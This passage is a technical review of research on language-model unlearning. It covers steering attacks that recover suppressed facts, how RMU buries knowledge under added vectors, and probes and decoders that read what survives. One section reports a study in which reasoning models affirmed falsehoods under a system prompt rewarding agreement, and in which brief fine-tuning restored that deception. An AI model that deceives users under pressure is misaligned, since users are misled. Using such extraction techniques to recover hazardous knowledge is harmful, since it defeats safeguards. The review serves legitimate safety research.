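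They also compared the unlearned model with the base model, which was not trained on the authors. The unlearned model's hidden states did not return to those of the base model, and they take this as a sign that the knowledge is suppressed or reorganised rather than removed. But the unlearned model should still retain knowledge of 198 authors that the base model never had, so the two models' hidden states would be far apart even after perfect erasure. A copy of Qwen fine-tuned only on those 198 authors would be a better comparison.

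### Does the best steering window match the drop?

The match is only partial, because steering already worked in the middle layers, while the cosine begins to fall about two thirds of the way through the model, around layer 19 in Qwen. A vector added in the middle layers stays in the residual stream and can still counteract suppression that happens later. The layers where steering works therefore don't show where the suppression takes place.

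The hidden states also changed in two different ways. Xiang and colleagues split the change for each question i into a shift g_ℓ that all the questions share at layer ℓ and a remainder ε_i that differs between them. The remainders average to zero, so

average squared distance = ‖g_ℓ‖² + average ‖ε_i‖²

For most languages, the shared shift had roughly the same length at every layer, and the growth in distance near the output came from the remainder. If the shared shift has length 0.1 at every layer, for example, it accounts for half of the average squared distance where the cosine is 0.99, but only 2.5% where the cosine has fallen to 0.8.

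The suppression vector averages over questions, so it captures only the part of the shift that they share. The late drop therefore mostly reflects changes that the vector doesn't contain, and gives little reason to expect the vector to work best in the late layers. Chinese was an exception, with a large increase in the shared shift between about layers 8 and 18.

Each layer was steered with the vector measured at that same layer. If steering fails in the early layers, the early vectors may be poor, or the early layers may be a bad place to add any vector. Adding one layer's vector at every other layer would separate these explanations.

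The hidden states also don't show which weights unlearning had to change, because small changes in early layers can build up into a large difference near the output. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning applied only at layer 30 left accuracy on the English forget set at 86.0%, about the same as before. At least in that model, changing a late layer alone was not enough to suppress the facts.

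### Choosing the best setting after the fact

Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength and window size based on results on the forget set, and their procedure picks the best window position the same way. They acknowledge that this estimates the most an attacker could extract with perfectly tuned steering, so it doesn't estimate what a single test with settings fixed in advance would recover.

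Choosing the best of many results also inflates the score by chance. A three-layer window has 26 possible positions in Qwen. Suppose the true recovery rate were 40% at every position, measured on 40 questions whose answers were each either recovered or not. Each position's result would have a standard error of about 8 points. If the results were independent across positions, the best of the 26 would average about 55%. Real windows overlap and use the same questions, so the inflation should be smaller, but trying several steering strengths increases it.

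An attacker who doesn't know the answers can't tune this way, but could tune on other authors whose answers they do know, then apply the chosen settings once to the forgotten authors. Xiang and colleagues already had an auxiliary set of authors, so they could have run this test on their own models. They also found that steering at every layer with a much smaller α removes the need for a window, so only the strength has to be chosen. Choosing a steering layer is difficult even in models that haven't unlearned anything.

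The tuned result is an upper bound only on what this kind of steering can recover. Another attack might recover more, so a low score would not show that the facts were gone.

### Why steering worked on TOFU this time

Seyitoğlu and colleagues attributed their failure on TOFU to how narrow its facts are. The later study recovered facts from the same benchmark by steering, which makes that explanation less convincing, although the two studies differ in nearly every other respect.

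| | Seyitoğlu and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B |
| Unlearning method | Not named | DPO, gradient ascent, NPO |
| Vector | Question minus its anonymised versions | Auxiliary unlearned model minus fine-tuned model |
| Questions per vector | One | All |
| Models needed | The unlearned model | Also the fine-tuned and auxiliary models |
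| Steering layer | Settings varied, best layer for TOFU not given | Best window of three or seven layers |
| Tokens steered | First token of the answer | Every token of the answer |
| Answers | 2,000 random samples per question | The most likely token at each step |
| Score | Frequency of a keyword | Agreement in meaning with the correct answer |

The kind of vector could plausibly explain the difference. An anonymised difference vector pushes the model toward a particular author, but the question already names that author. If the model identifies the author from the name and something later blocks the answer, a stronger signal for the name may not help. A suppression vector acts on the block, while the question still determines which fact the model retrieves.

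Steering every token could matter just as much for TOFU. The fact often comes late in a full-sentence answer, and the effect of steering only the first token may have faded by then.

Testing both kinds of vector on the same unlearned Qwen model, at every layer and with the same tokens steered, would show how much the choice of vector affects the result. If anonymised vectors also recovered the facts from the middle layers, the 2024 failure would have more to do with how the researchers applied the vector than with how narrow the facts were.

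## Unlearning applied at one chosen layer

Xiang and colleagues used unlearning methods that could update every layer, so they had to infer from the hidden states where the facts became inaccessible. RMU acts on hidden states at a layer the developer chooses, so researchers know in advance which hidden states can change and can examine a concept direction at that layer.

### The RMU loss

RMU appeared in 2024 with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. The studies below use its 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The forget set contains research papers and code on those subjects, and the retain set is usually Wikipedia text.

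Write h(x) for the hidden state of a text x at the chosen layer, and h₀(x) for the same state in the original model. RMU minimises

E_forget ‖h(x) − cu‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where u is a random vector of length 1, drawn once before training, c sets how far out the target lies, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term pulls all forget-set states toward the single point cu, and the second holds retain-set states in place.

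*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer chat model, with c set to 6.5 and α to 1,200. Only layers 5, 6 and 7 were updated. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, it fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

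If training reduced the first term to zero for every token, all forget-set texts would have the same hidden state, and no probe at that layer could distinguish them. But training leaves some error. Dang and colleagues write the trained state as cu + ε, so anything that still distinguishes the texts must be in ε. They found that with c at 5 or 10, most states had a cosine near 1 with u. Even at a cosine of 0.99, a state of length 6.5 has a component of length 0.92 at right angles to u. If the original states were short, that component could hold much of what they contained.

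### How a large vector can bury a concept

Suppose training adds 6.5u to a hidden state of length 2 whose component along some concept direction is 0.6. Because u is random, it should be nearly at right angles to the concept direction, so the component stays close to 0.6 while the state's length rises to about 6.8. The component therefore drops from 0.30 to 0.09 of the total length, and this share matters because later layers rescale their input to a standard length.

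The weights of those later layers haven't changed, but the layers now receive the concept at less than a third of its usual strength, along with a large vector unlike anything in their training. A new probe could compensate for the weaker signal by using larger weights, so the concept would remain readable even though the model could no longer use it.

The measured concept direction could still look very different. If RMU adds cu to the activations on texts about the concept and leaves those on other texts unchanged, the difference in means changes from v to v + cu. If v has length 2, the cosine between the old and new directions is only 0.29, even though v is still fully present.

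Fragmentation scores could also be misleading. If the real names trigger the added vector and their substitutes don't, every anonymised difference vector gains the same term cu. This makes the vectors more aligned, which Peleg and colleagues would interpret as intact knowledge. Steering at that layer with one of these vectors would add more of u and strengthen the unlearning. The RMU runs by Peleg and colleagues are a poor test of this, since most showed little sign of unlearning.

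### The jump at layer 8

In 2024, two researchers found evidence of such an added vector in a short, informal analysis of a published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They gave the original and unlearned models the same dangerous questions and compared the hidden states at the last token. The states diverged sharply at the input to layer 8, which is the output of layer 7, where the RMU loss applies, and their length also jumped there. The unlearned model answered these questions with gibberish, such as long runs of line breaks.

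They concluded that RMU works largely by flooding the residual stream with an irrelevant vector whenever the text is about a forgotten subject. Part of the lost ability could be recovered, which supports this account, but a significant part could not.

To explain the second part, they suggested that RMU changes what certain neurons write to the residual stream but not what makes them fire. Neurons that used to help with these questions may now write the random vector instead of their earlier contribution. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

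### How the layer and the coefficient interact

Dang and colleagues tried to explain RMU's effect on the output mathematically. Let g stand for all the layers above the chosen one, J for the matrix of its derivatives at cu, and W for the matrix that produces the logits. For a small error ε,

logits ≈ W g(cu) + W J ε

They predicted that the logits would be more random and the model less confident. To test this, they recorded the largest logit at each of 30 generated tokens per WMDP question. The values were lower than in the original model, as expected, but also more tightly clustered. The clustering may arise because the formula's first term is the same for every forget-set prompt, which should make the model respond in much the same way to every question.

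They also argue that a larger c brings the hidden states closer in direction to u. They treat unlearning as a disturbance to the average forget-set state h̄, approximate the later layers by their derivatives J, and solve for the c that changes the later layers' output least:

c = (‖J(h̄ − ε)‖ / ‖Ju‖) × cos(Ju, J(h̄ − ε))

Since the ratio is positive, they conclude that c and the cosine rise together. This is a loose argument, because unlearning is supposed to change the output and h̄ is fixed before training begins. A simpler calculation gives the same result. If training leaves an error of length e at right angles to u, the cosine between the trained state and u is

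c / √(c² + e²)

When e = 1, the cosine is 0.71 for c = 1 and 0.98 for c = 5. The measured cosines also rose with c. Larger values of c lowered WMDP accuracy more, but also lowered MMLU accuracy more.

Next, they kept c at 6.5 and applied RMU at each layer from 3 to 31. It worked at layers 3 to 10, where the norms of the forget-set states started below 6.5 and grew toward it during training. It failed at layers 11 to 31, where the norms were already above 6.5 and hardly changed, so the forget loss did not converge.

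This pattern supports the idea that RMU buries information. To reach cu at a late layer, training would have to cancel most of what the earlier layers had written to the residual stream. The loss allows this, but 500 training steps on three layers didn't achieve it. RMU succeeded only where it could add a vector longer than the existing state.

Adaptive RMU, their remedy, replaces the fixed target with

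β‖h₀(x)‖u

With β at 5, the target is always five times as long as the original state, whichever layer the developer chooses. At layer 7, this lowered accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, with MMLU at 55.0%. The gains over ordinary RMU were larger at later layers:

| Unlearning layers | Further drop in biology accuracy | Further drop in cybersecurity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | 13.1% | 3.6% |
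| 11 to 31 | 15.6% | 9.6% |

Ordinary RMU's failure at late layers therefore depends on the coefficient c as well as the layer. Dang and colleagues give another reason to increase c with depth. When they added the same noise to a hidden state, deeper layers were less sensitive to it, so a late layer should need a larger disturbance for the same effect.

### Replacing the random vector with a concept

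Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what happens if the added vector has a meaning. They trained a logistic probe on the original model at layer 7, for example to tell truthful answers from false ones, and used its direction w, scaled to length 1. Their forget loss pulls each forget-set state toward

h₀(x) + cw

They apply this to the output of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream.

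The new loss's target contains the original state, whereas RMU's target replaces it, but the two lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. With a random vector in place of w, the new loss reduced Zephyr-7B's average WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%, compared with 26.5% for RMU. A model can therefore fall to chance accuracy even when its training target preserves the whole original state, so chance accuracy doesn't show that a direction was erased.

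In a related run, the hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with those of the original model. Adding a perpendicular vector nine times as long to the original state would produce the same value, so the low cosine does not show that the original state was lost.

The random vector has to stay fixed during training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at each step, WMDP accuracy stayed at 53.1% and the cosine similarity with the original states was 0.98. They attribute this to updates cancelling each other out. Random vectors average out to nearly zero, so the average target is the original state.

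The meaningful vectors changed the models' behaviour in the expected directions. All values in the table are percentages, and the model is Zephyr-7B unless otherwise noted.

| Concept | What the test counts | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Correct multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Positive sentiment | Negative film reviews labelled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
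| Refusal (Llama-3-8B) | Refusals of harmless requests | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| French | Text continuations containing French | 22 | 23 | 51 |
| Naming a capital | Correct capitals, given only the country's name | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| Five worked examples (Qwen2.5-7B) | School mathematics problems solved without examples | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 |

Unlearning was weaker in the Qwen2.5 run, where WMDP accuracy fell only from 64.4% to 41.6% and MMLU also dropped, from 71.8% to 58.7%.

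Film reviews and capital cities are unrelated to the forget set, so the training must have affected other kinds of text too. Using Wikipedia text as the retain set evidently didn't confine the vector to dangerous subjects. An auditor who compares forget-set questions with neutral ones should therefore expect some of the vector in the model's activations on the neutral ones too.

### Ablation that reverses a direction

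Dang and colleagues also tested what they call ablation, with the target

h₀(x) − c(h₀(x)·w)w

Subtracting c times the component along w would remove that component exactly if c were 1. But the truthfulness experiment on Zephyr-7B uses a c of 50, which turns a component of 1 into −49. Unlearning with this target lowered WMDP accuracy to 32.9% and the truthfulness score from 39.0% to 26.1%. The target reverses the concept and makes it far stronger, so these results can't show what happens when a direction is removed.

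Ablation with a random vector left WMDP accuracy at 50.2%, presumably because the states had little component along that vector to begin with. Dang and colleagues prove that the cosine between a random direction and a given concept direction is larger than ε in size with a probability of at most

2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is less than three in a billion.

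The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely, but RMU draws the entries of its vector between 0 and 1, so two RMU vectors have a cosine of about 0.75. An RMU vector should still be almost at right angles to a concept direction whose positive and negative entries roughly cancel.

### Deeper layers and steering without training

Most of these experiments used layer 7. Dang and colleagues repeated the truthfulness test on Zephyr-7B at layers 15 and 30, choosing a new coefficient for each:

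| Unlearning layer | c | WMDP, random vector | WMDP, truth vector | TruthfulQA, truth vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 54.4 | 54.4 | 39.0 |
| 7 | 14 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 44.9 |
| 15 | 35 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 42.0 |
| 30 | 2,600 | 47.9 | 32.0 | 38.4 |

The gain in truthfulness shrank at layer 15 and disappeared at layer 30. The truth vector still lowered WMDP accuracy considerably at layer 30, but the random vector had little effect there, even at a coefficient of 2,600.

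The ablation version also damaged general ability more at deeper layers. Dang and colleagues suggest that concepts are more entangled there, so disrupting one harms others. But at layer 30 the random vector lowered MMLU to 30.9%, compared with 46.8% for the truth vector. The very large coefficient used there (3,200) seems a more likely cause than anything specific to truthfulness.

They also steered the original model with the truth vector. This made answers more truthful but did not produce unlearning. As the coefficient rose, WMDP and MMLU accuracy either stayed the same or fell together.

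One likely reason is that this kind of steering affects every prompt in the same way, while training can teach the model to add the vector mainly when the text is about a forgotten subject. The trained layers must detect the subject to do this, so at least its general topic must remain readable where the vector is added, though individual facts need not. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may mask knowledge instead of erasing it, and that the knowledge can resurface.

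### Two other ways of choosing the layer

In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) choose the layer by the quality of the model's refusals. They average the hidden states for questions the model already declines to answer, because the questions are harmful or concern invented things, and subtract the average for the forget set. Then they train one layer's MLP to add this difference to forget-set states and leave retain-set states unchanged.

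They expected middle layers to work best. They measure how similar the model's responses are to apologies for not having the information, which they want, and to refusals on irrelevant grounds, such as danger. They then choose the layer with the largest gap between the two similarities.

Their main score combines word overlap with the correct answers on the forget set (F) and the retain set (R), each between 0 and 1:

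100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

On questions about invented contracts, where a lower score is better, Llama-2-7B scored 7.8 after LUNAR, while a copy fine-tuned only on the retain set scored 34.1. That copy never learned the forgotten contracts, but it guesses, and its guesses share some words with the right answers. The LUNAR model scores lower because it declines to answer, so the score is weak evidence of what remains in its hidden states.

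Shen and colleagues also report some evidence against the simplest version of burying, in which the original state lies intact under the added vector. If that were true, subtracting the vector should restore the correct answers. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, subtracting it left word overlap with the correct answers at zero. Skipping the trained layers raised the overlap in Llama-2-7B only from 0.007 to 0.117, partly through chance matches. The training changes the MLP's weights heavily, so the MLP's original contribution may be lost, even though the states entering the trained layer are unchanged.

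In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested steering at six of the 26 layers in gemma-2-2b-it (3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned collection. At each layer, they selected the 10, 50 or 100 features most associated with the cybersecurity forget set and steered with them as the model ran. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions dropped most at layer 3 and progressively less at deeper layers.

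This comparison changed no weights, so it erased nothing at any layer. An early disturbance also passes through more layers than a late one, and could lower accuracy by disrupting the model in general. Lower accuracy on the cybersecurity questions therefore doesn't establish a loss specific to cybersecurity. Wang and colleagues then trained the weights of layers 1 to 3 to push forget-set states toward features that were barely active on the forget set, but they again judged forgetting by accuracy.

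These ways of choosing a layer therefore answer different questions:

| Approach | Layer | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| RMU with c at 6.5 | Worked at 3 to 10 of 32 | Multiple-choice accuracy |
| Adding a concept vector | 7, with tests at 15 and 30 of 32 | Multiple-choice accuracy and side behaviours |
| LUNAR | The layer with the best refusals | Word overlap and similarity to a suitable refusal |
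| Sparse-autoencoder steering | 3 had the largest effect of six tested | Accuracy on cybersecurity questions |

### Testing on both sides of the unlearning layer

When RMU acts at layer 7 and updates layers 5 to 7, every measurement at the output of layer 4 gives the same result as before unlearning. This would be true even if training had erased every trace of the subject from layer 7 upward.

Measuring below the trained layers is still a useful check. If the hidden states there differ from the original model's, the two runs must have differed in something other than the unlearning, such as the prompt format. The measurement also shows how much information about the subject reaches the trained layers.

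To find out what the unlearning did, an auditor also has to measure above the layer where it was applied. The input to layer 8 shows the immediate effect, and a later layer shows what the unchanged part of the model does with the result. At both points, it is better to test whether a probe can tell forget-set texts apart, such as passages about two different viruses, than whether it can tell them from other texts. The second test is easy to pass when only one group's activations contain a large added vector, even if all other information about that group is gone.

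Measuring concept directions at a fixed depth, such as the 80% that Peleg and colleagues recommend, can miss the effect of unlearning. If a developer applied RMU at layer 30 of a 32-layer model and updated layers 28 to 30, every concept direction at 80% depth, around layer 26, would be intact however thorough the unlearning was.

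## What probes and decoders still read after unlearning

A steering test can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong vector, layer or strength. Probes avoid most of these choices because they only read the hidden states. But a probe needs training, and what it learns from that training can be mistaken for knowledge the model kept.

### A trigger that stays readable

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, applied unlearning to a behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. They used QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1 for short), two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each has 32 billion parameters, more than the models in the experiments described so far. Both sometimes affirm a falsehood when the prompt rewards it, though they otherwise answer the same question correctly.

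Most of the forget set consists of questions that the model answered under two conditions. In the neutral condition, the prompt is only a question, such as which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942. The pressured condition adds a system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) under which the model's most important objective is to keep the user happy by agreeing, and the user suggests Sydney. R1 answered "Darwin" in the neutral condition but under pressure said that Sydney was absolutely correct. Tang and Khanna kept only questions where the model's answer changed in this way. A smaller part of the forget set uses other pressures, such as asking the model to act as a drug company's public relations representative.

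The main method they probed is counterfactual distillation, which minimises

L = −E[log p(t, y | x, c⁺)]

where x is the question, c⁺ is the pressured context, and t and y are the reasoning and answer that the original model gave in the neutral condition. The model therefore learns to respond under pressure as it did without it. By an AI judge's count, deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 0.7% of test questions in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1.

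Tang and Khanna then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, at every eighth layer up to layer 64. They trained new logistic probes to tell pressured prompts from neutral ones. They also took the difference between the original model's mean hidden states in the two conditions and measured how far the hidden states from pressured prompts lay along that direction.

| Measurement | QwQ | R1 |
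|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before unlearning | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probe accuracy after unlearning | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Cosine between old and new directions, layer 8 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Average projection of pressured states before unlearning, layer 56 | +176 | +210 |
| Average projection of pressured states after unlearning, layer 56 | −171 | −126 |

Most pressured prompts contain the same instruction, so a probe can reach high accuracy just by detecting that instruction. It could probably do so even in a model that had never deceived anyone, so the high accuracy is not evidence that the tendency to deceive survived.

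The accuracy does show that the models still encoded a context they had largely stopped using. After unlearning, QwQ's reasoning under pressure mentioned the user in 34% of samples, down from 99.8%. Each model also kept only 2 of 30 secrets that a system prompt had instructed it to keep, compared with 27 and 28 before.

The sign change at layer 56 is harder to interpret because Tang and Khanna give the average projection only for pressured prompts. If neutral prompts in QwQ averaged 0 both before and after unlearning, the pressured prompts would have moved from 176 above them to 171 below. A new probe could then separate the groups about as well as before by reversing its weights, but the old probe, with its cut-off near 88, would label nearly every prompt neutral.

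But if the neutral prompts were at about −171 all along, the training would have moved the pressured prompts to match them, as intended. The new probe would then have to separate the two groups along some other direction.

In both cases the instruction can stay readable in the early layers, because later layers change the residual stream by adding to it. Suppose the early layers write +20 along the layer-56 direction and the later layers used to add +156, for a total of +176. If the later layers now add −191, the total becomes −171, even though the early contribution hasn't changed.

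Tang and Khanna also tested whether the models still encoded a tendency to give in on particular questions. They trained a probe to predict which questions the original model would answer deceptively, but its AUROC was at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on R1, where chance is 0.5. They conclude that one can't tell from these hidden states whether such a tendency survives unlearning. The probe may have done poorly partly because it read the last token of the prompt. These models reason at length after the prompt and may not have settled on an answer by then.

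The unlearning was easy to reverse. Ten fine-tuning steps on pressured questions with deceptive answers raised the share of deceptive-looking answers from 1.1% to 65.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 82.5% in R1. Tang and Khanna suggest that a few gradient steps can cancel the late shift, but they didn't remove the shift directly to test this.

Another of their results may count against that explanation. A variant with an added penalty on deceptive answers had the same probe profile. They trained two versions of this variant and don't say which one they probed. The version that applies the penalty per token withstood the same ten steps, with only 3.3% of QwQ's answers flagged. If they probed that version, the same late shift occurred in a model that relearned the behaviour quickly and in one that didn't.

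### Generating answers from each layer

The probes above sort prompts into two groups, which is far easier than producing a forgotten fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders that generate whole answers from the hidden states at a given layer. They had reason to look there because their theorem shows that the last hidden state can contain a fact that the output matrix filters out.

Each decoder is a matrix that converts the hidden state at one layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each decoder on 80% of the forget-set questions and their answers, for up to 50 passes, and tested it on the remaining 20%. For Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each decoder has about 131 million weights.

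They tested three benchmarks, each with its own model and score:

- On TOFU, they unlearned 20 invented authors from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and checked whether the generated answer implied the correct one.
- On the news part of MUSE, they used Llama-2-7B and measured word overlap, both for continuing 100 articles and for answering 100 short questions about the news.
- On WMDP's biology questions, they used Zephyr-7B. They turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones, and an AI judge graded the answers from 1 to 4.

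On TOFU, decoders recovered more from the hidden states than the unlearned models' answers contained, for almost all the methods. On MUSE, decoders at several layers reproduced substantial parts of the articles, and decoders at the final layers scored higher on the questions than the models did. For example, one question was in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a decoder at layer 28 of each gave the correct year, 2005.

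The WMDP results suggest that a decoder can recover information that a multiple-choice test misses. RMU had the lowest accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and 42.5% for NPO. Yet the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. Earlier linear probes had also made RMU look successful, but they only chose among the listed answers. If RMU masks information with a large vector, as the work on its unlearning layer suggests, a decoder trained on the RMU model's states could learn to compensate for that vector.

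If a decoder recovers an answer at layer 28 that the model doesn't give, layers 29 to 31 may have overwritten the answer before it reached the output matrix. So these results don't show that the facts reach the output matrix without affecting its output, which is the case the theorem covers.

The models' own answers also still revealed the material in some cases. All scores are out of 100, and lower scores mean less leakage.

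| Method | TOFU answers | MUSE articles | MUSE questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 22.4 | 22.5 | 53.4 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 0.3 | 41.3 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 13.9 | 47.1 |
| RMU | 17.4 | – | – |
| SURE | – | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| SAM | – | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 0.9 | 40.1 |

SURE and SAM are designed to make forgotten material harder to recover, and PARS is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. NPO, SURE and SAM nearly eliminated verbatim copying, yet articles could still be recovered from these models' hidden states. But on the MUSE questions, every unlearned model kept at least 60% of the original score, so finding the facts in the hidden states is less surprising.

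### Has the decoder read the answer or learned it?

The decoder is trained on most of the forget set, so it could learn some of the missing material itself. Testing it on held-out questions rules out memorisation of those answers, but it doesn't rule out learning from related ones.

TOFU makes this a serious concern because it has 20 questions about each author. If Reisizadeh and colleagues divided the questions at random, the decoder was trained on about 16 of them. The answers repeat the same birthplaces, genres and book titles, and the hidden states encode which author the question is about. So the decoder could learn to associate an author's name with crime fiction and then answer a held-out question about genre, even if the model had lost that fact. Holding out every question about some of the authors would prevent this.

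The comparison with the model's own answers is also uneven, because the decoder was trained on the forget set and the model's output matrix was not. It would be fairer to train the output matrix on the same questions before testing both. Any advantage for an earlier layer would then be harder to attribute to the extra training.

Reisizadeh and colleagues include the original model, which shows roughly how much a decoder can recover when the knowledge is intact. They don't include a baseline model that never learned the forget set, such as one fine-tuned only on the other 180 TOFU authors.

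An experiment on making image classifiers unlearn aeroplanes suggests that this baseline could be high. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained with the original labels recognised 98.2% of aeroplane images from the original model's hidden states, and 45.1% from those of a model retrained without aeroplanes. The retrained model had never learned that class, so the probe must have relied on general visual features. An unlearned model with a probe accuracy of 45% could therefore have kept nothing specific to aeroplanes. The baseline may be different for language decoders, but this result shows why it would be wrong to assume it is zero.

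Some probes give the same result whether or not unlearning worked. Rupa and Andy trained eight small models, each on one secret, such as a number or a name, and then tried to make each model unlearn it. Four models stopped producing the secret and four did not, but the probe had perfect accuracy on all eight. Rupa and Andy call this probe saturated by construction, because each model had memorised only one string and the probe only had to recognise that string.

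Researchers can also test for leftover knowledge without training a decoder, by rewording the questions they ask the unlearned model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with a model that had never learned the facts. Those that matched it on the phrasings used in training still gave the facts higher probability than it did when the questions were reworded, by an average of 2.82 nats (each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). The test found leftover knowledge in 77% to 87% of models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO and a similar method. A decoder's own learning can't explain this result, but the test detects only knowledge that the model still expresses.

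Differences between unlearning methods are stronger evidence than raw decoder scores because every decoder received the same training. If a decoder recovers more from an RMU model than from an NPO model, the gap is hard to explain by what the decoder learned from the training questions alone. The hidden states must differ in how much information they contain or in how easily a linear map can use it.

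### Training a model against its decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues' proposed remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression or PARS, trains decoders at several layers while it unlearns. The decoders learn to predict the forget set from the hidden states, and the model learns to make their predictions worse:

L = L_forget + α L_retain − (β/k) L_decoder

L_decoder is the sum of the prediction losses of decoders at k layers. It is subtracted in the training loss, which therefore falls when the decoders' losses rise. The forget term is NPO. The decoders read layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of the small Llama model for TOFU, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B for MUSE.

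PARS helped most on MUSE when Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models on part of the forget set. Afterwards, the PARS model scored 26.8 on reproducing articles, while the other methods scored between 39.5 and 78.9. On MUSE's questions, it scored 45.3 and the others scored between 49.5 and 57.1. On TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning.

These gains are smaller than the paper's introduction claims. The introduction reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage across 64 sampled answers. The results table shows a TOFU score of 13.0 and leakage of 73.7, compared with 84.3 for the original model, a reduction of about 13%.

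PARS may also make the forgotten text conspicuous. Min-K%++ measures how likely a text's least predictable tokens are under a model. With PARS, this score fell from −1.8 to −104.6 on the forget set, while the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. A model never trained on these biographies would presumably score somewhat low on them, but not this low, so an auditor might be able to identify the forgotten text by its score. Suppressing what a decoder can read therefore does not make the model equivalent to one that never learned the text.

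### A grammar in which the deleted rules are known

A probe can avoid learning the forgotten material if its training data contains none of it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, could leave that material out because they trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols, which the grammar replaces with a pair of lower-level symbols. It then replaces each of those with another pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to more than one symbol, so the researchers know exactly which rules produced each sequence.

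A model with 12.6 million parameters was trained on the full grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. This is closer to fine-tuning on a retain set alone than to unlearning in the usual sense, because no term in the loss penalises the deleted rules.

The researchers measured behaviour by counting how often the model used a deleted rule when it generated sequences. To test the hidden states, they trained a linear probe to identify the symbol behind a group of tokens, using only kept rules for training and deleted rules for testing. Suppose a symbol can become "ab" or "cd", and the grammar loses "cd". A probe trained on "ab" can identify "cd" as the same symbol only if the model still represents the two alike. The forget-set decoders lack this safeguard because their training was not limited to kept material.

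The model soon stopped using deleted rules. Their share of the rules in its output fell from one half to nearly zero, starting with the rules that produce the final tokens and ending with those at the top of the hierarchy. The time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to

k^(ℓ/2)

where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three kept rules, the top of the four levels should take about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues explain this by the strength of the training signal, which weakens as the link between a rule and the next token becomes more indirect. They acknowledge that their derivation is only justified for the bottom level.

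The probe remained almost perfectly accurate long after the behaviour had gone, and its accuracy fell only after orders of magnitude more training. During that interval, the model could still use a context written with deleted rules to predict a continuation that used kept rules. But its own output used kept rules almost exclusively, even when the prompt contained deleted ones, so a prompting test would have missed what the probe could read.

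This is good evidence that the model retained the rules, although the rules differ from facts about Harry Potter. The probe tests whether the model recognises two forms of the same symbol in the prompt, not whether it can retrieve something the prompt doesn't contain.

### Does longer training erode what survives?

In the grammar experiments, it eventually does. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random drift in the weights, and they tested this by changing the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. If successive steps push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance proportional to ηt after t steps. If the steps are random, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as η√t. Covering a given distance should then take

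t ∝ 1/η for steady movement and t ∝ 1/η² for random drift.

The time to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time to lose the representations was inversely proportional to its square. Lowering the learning rate tenfold should therefore make suppression take ten times longer and the loss of representations a hundred times longer. A developer who unlearns at a lower learning rate would leave a longer period in which the behaviour is gone but the information remains.

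Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The share of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations deteriorated at the same rate as before, so continued suppression didn't cause the deterioration. Pulling the weights back toward their original values delayed or prevented it. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, could speed it up.

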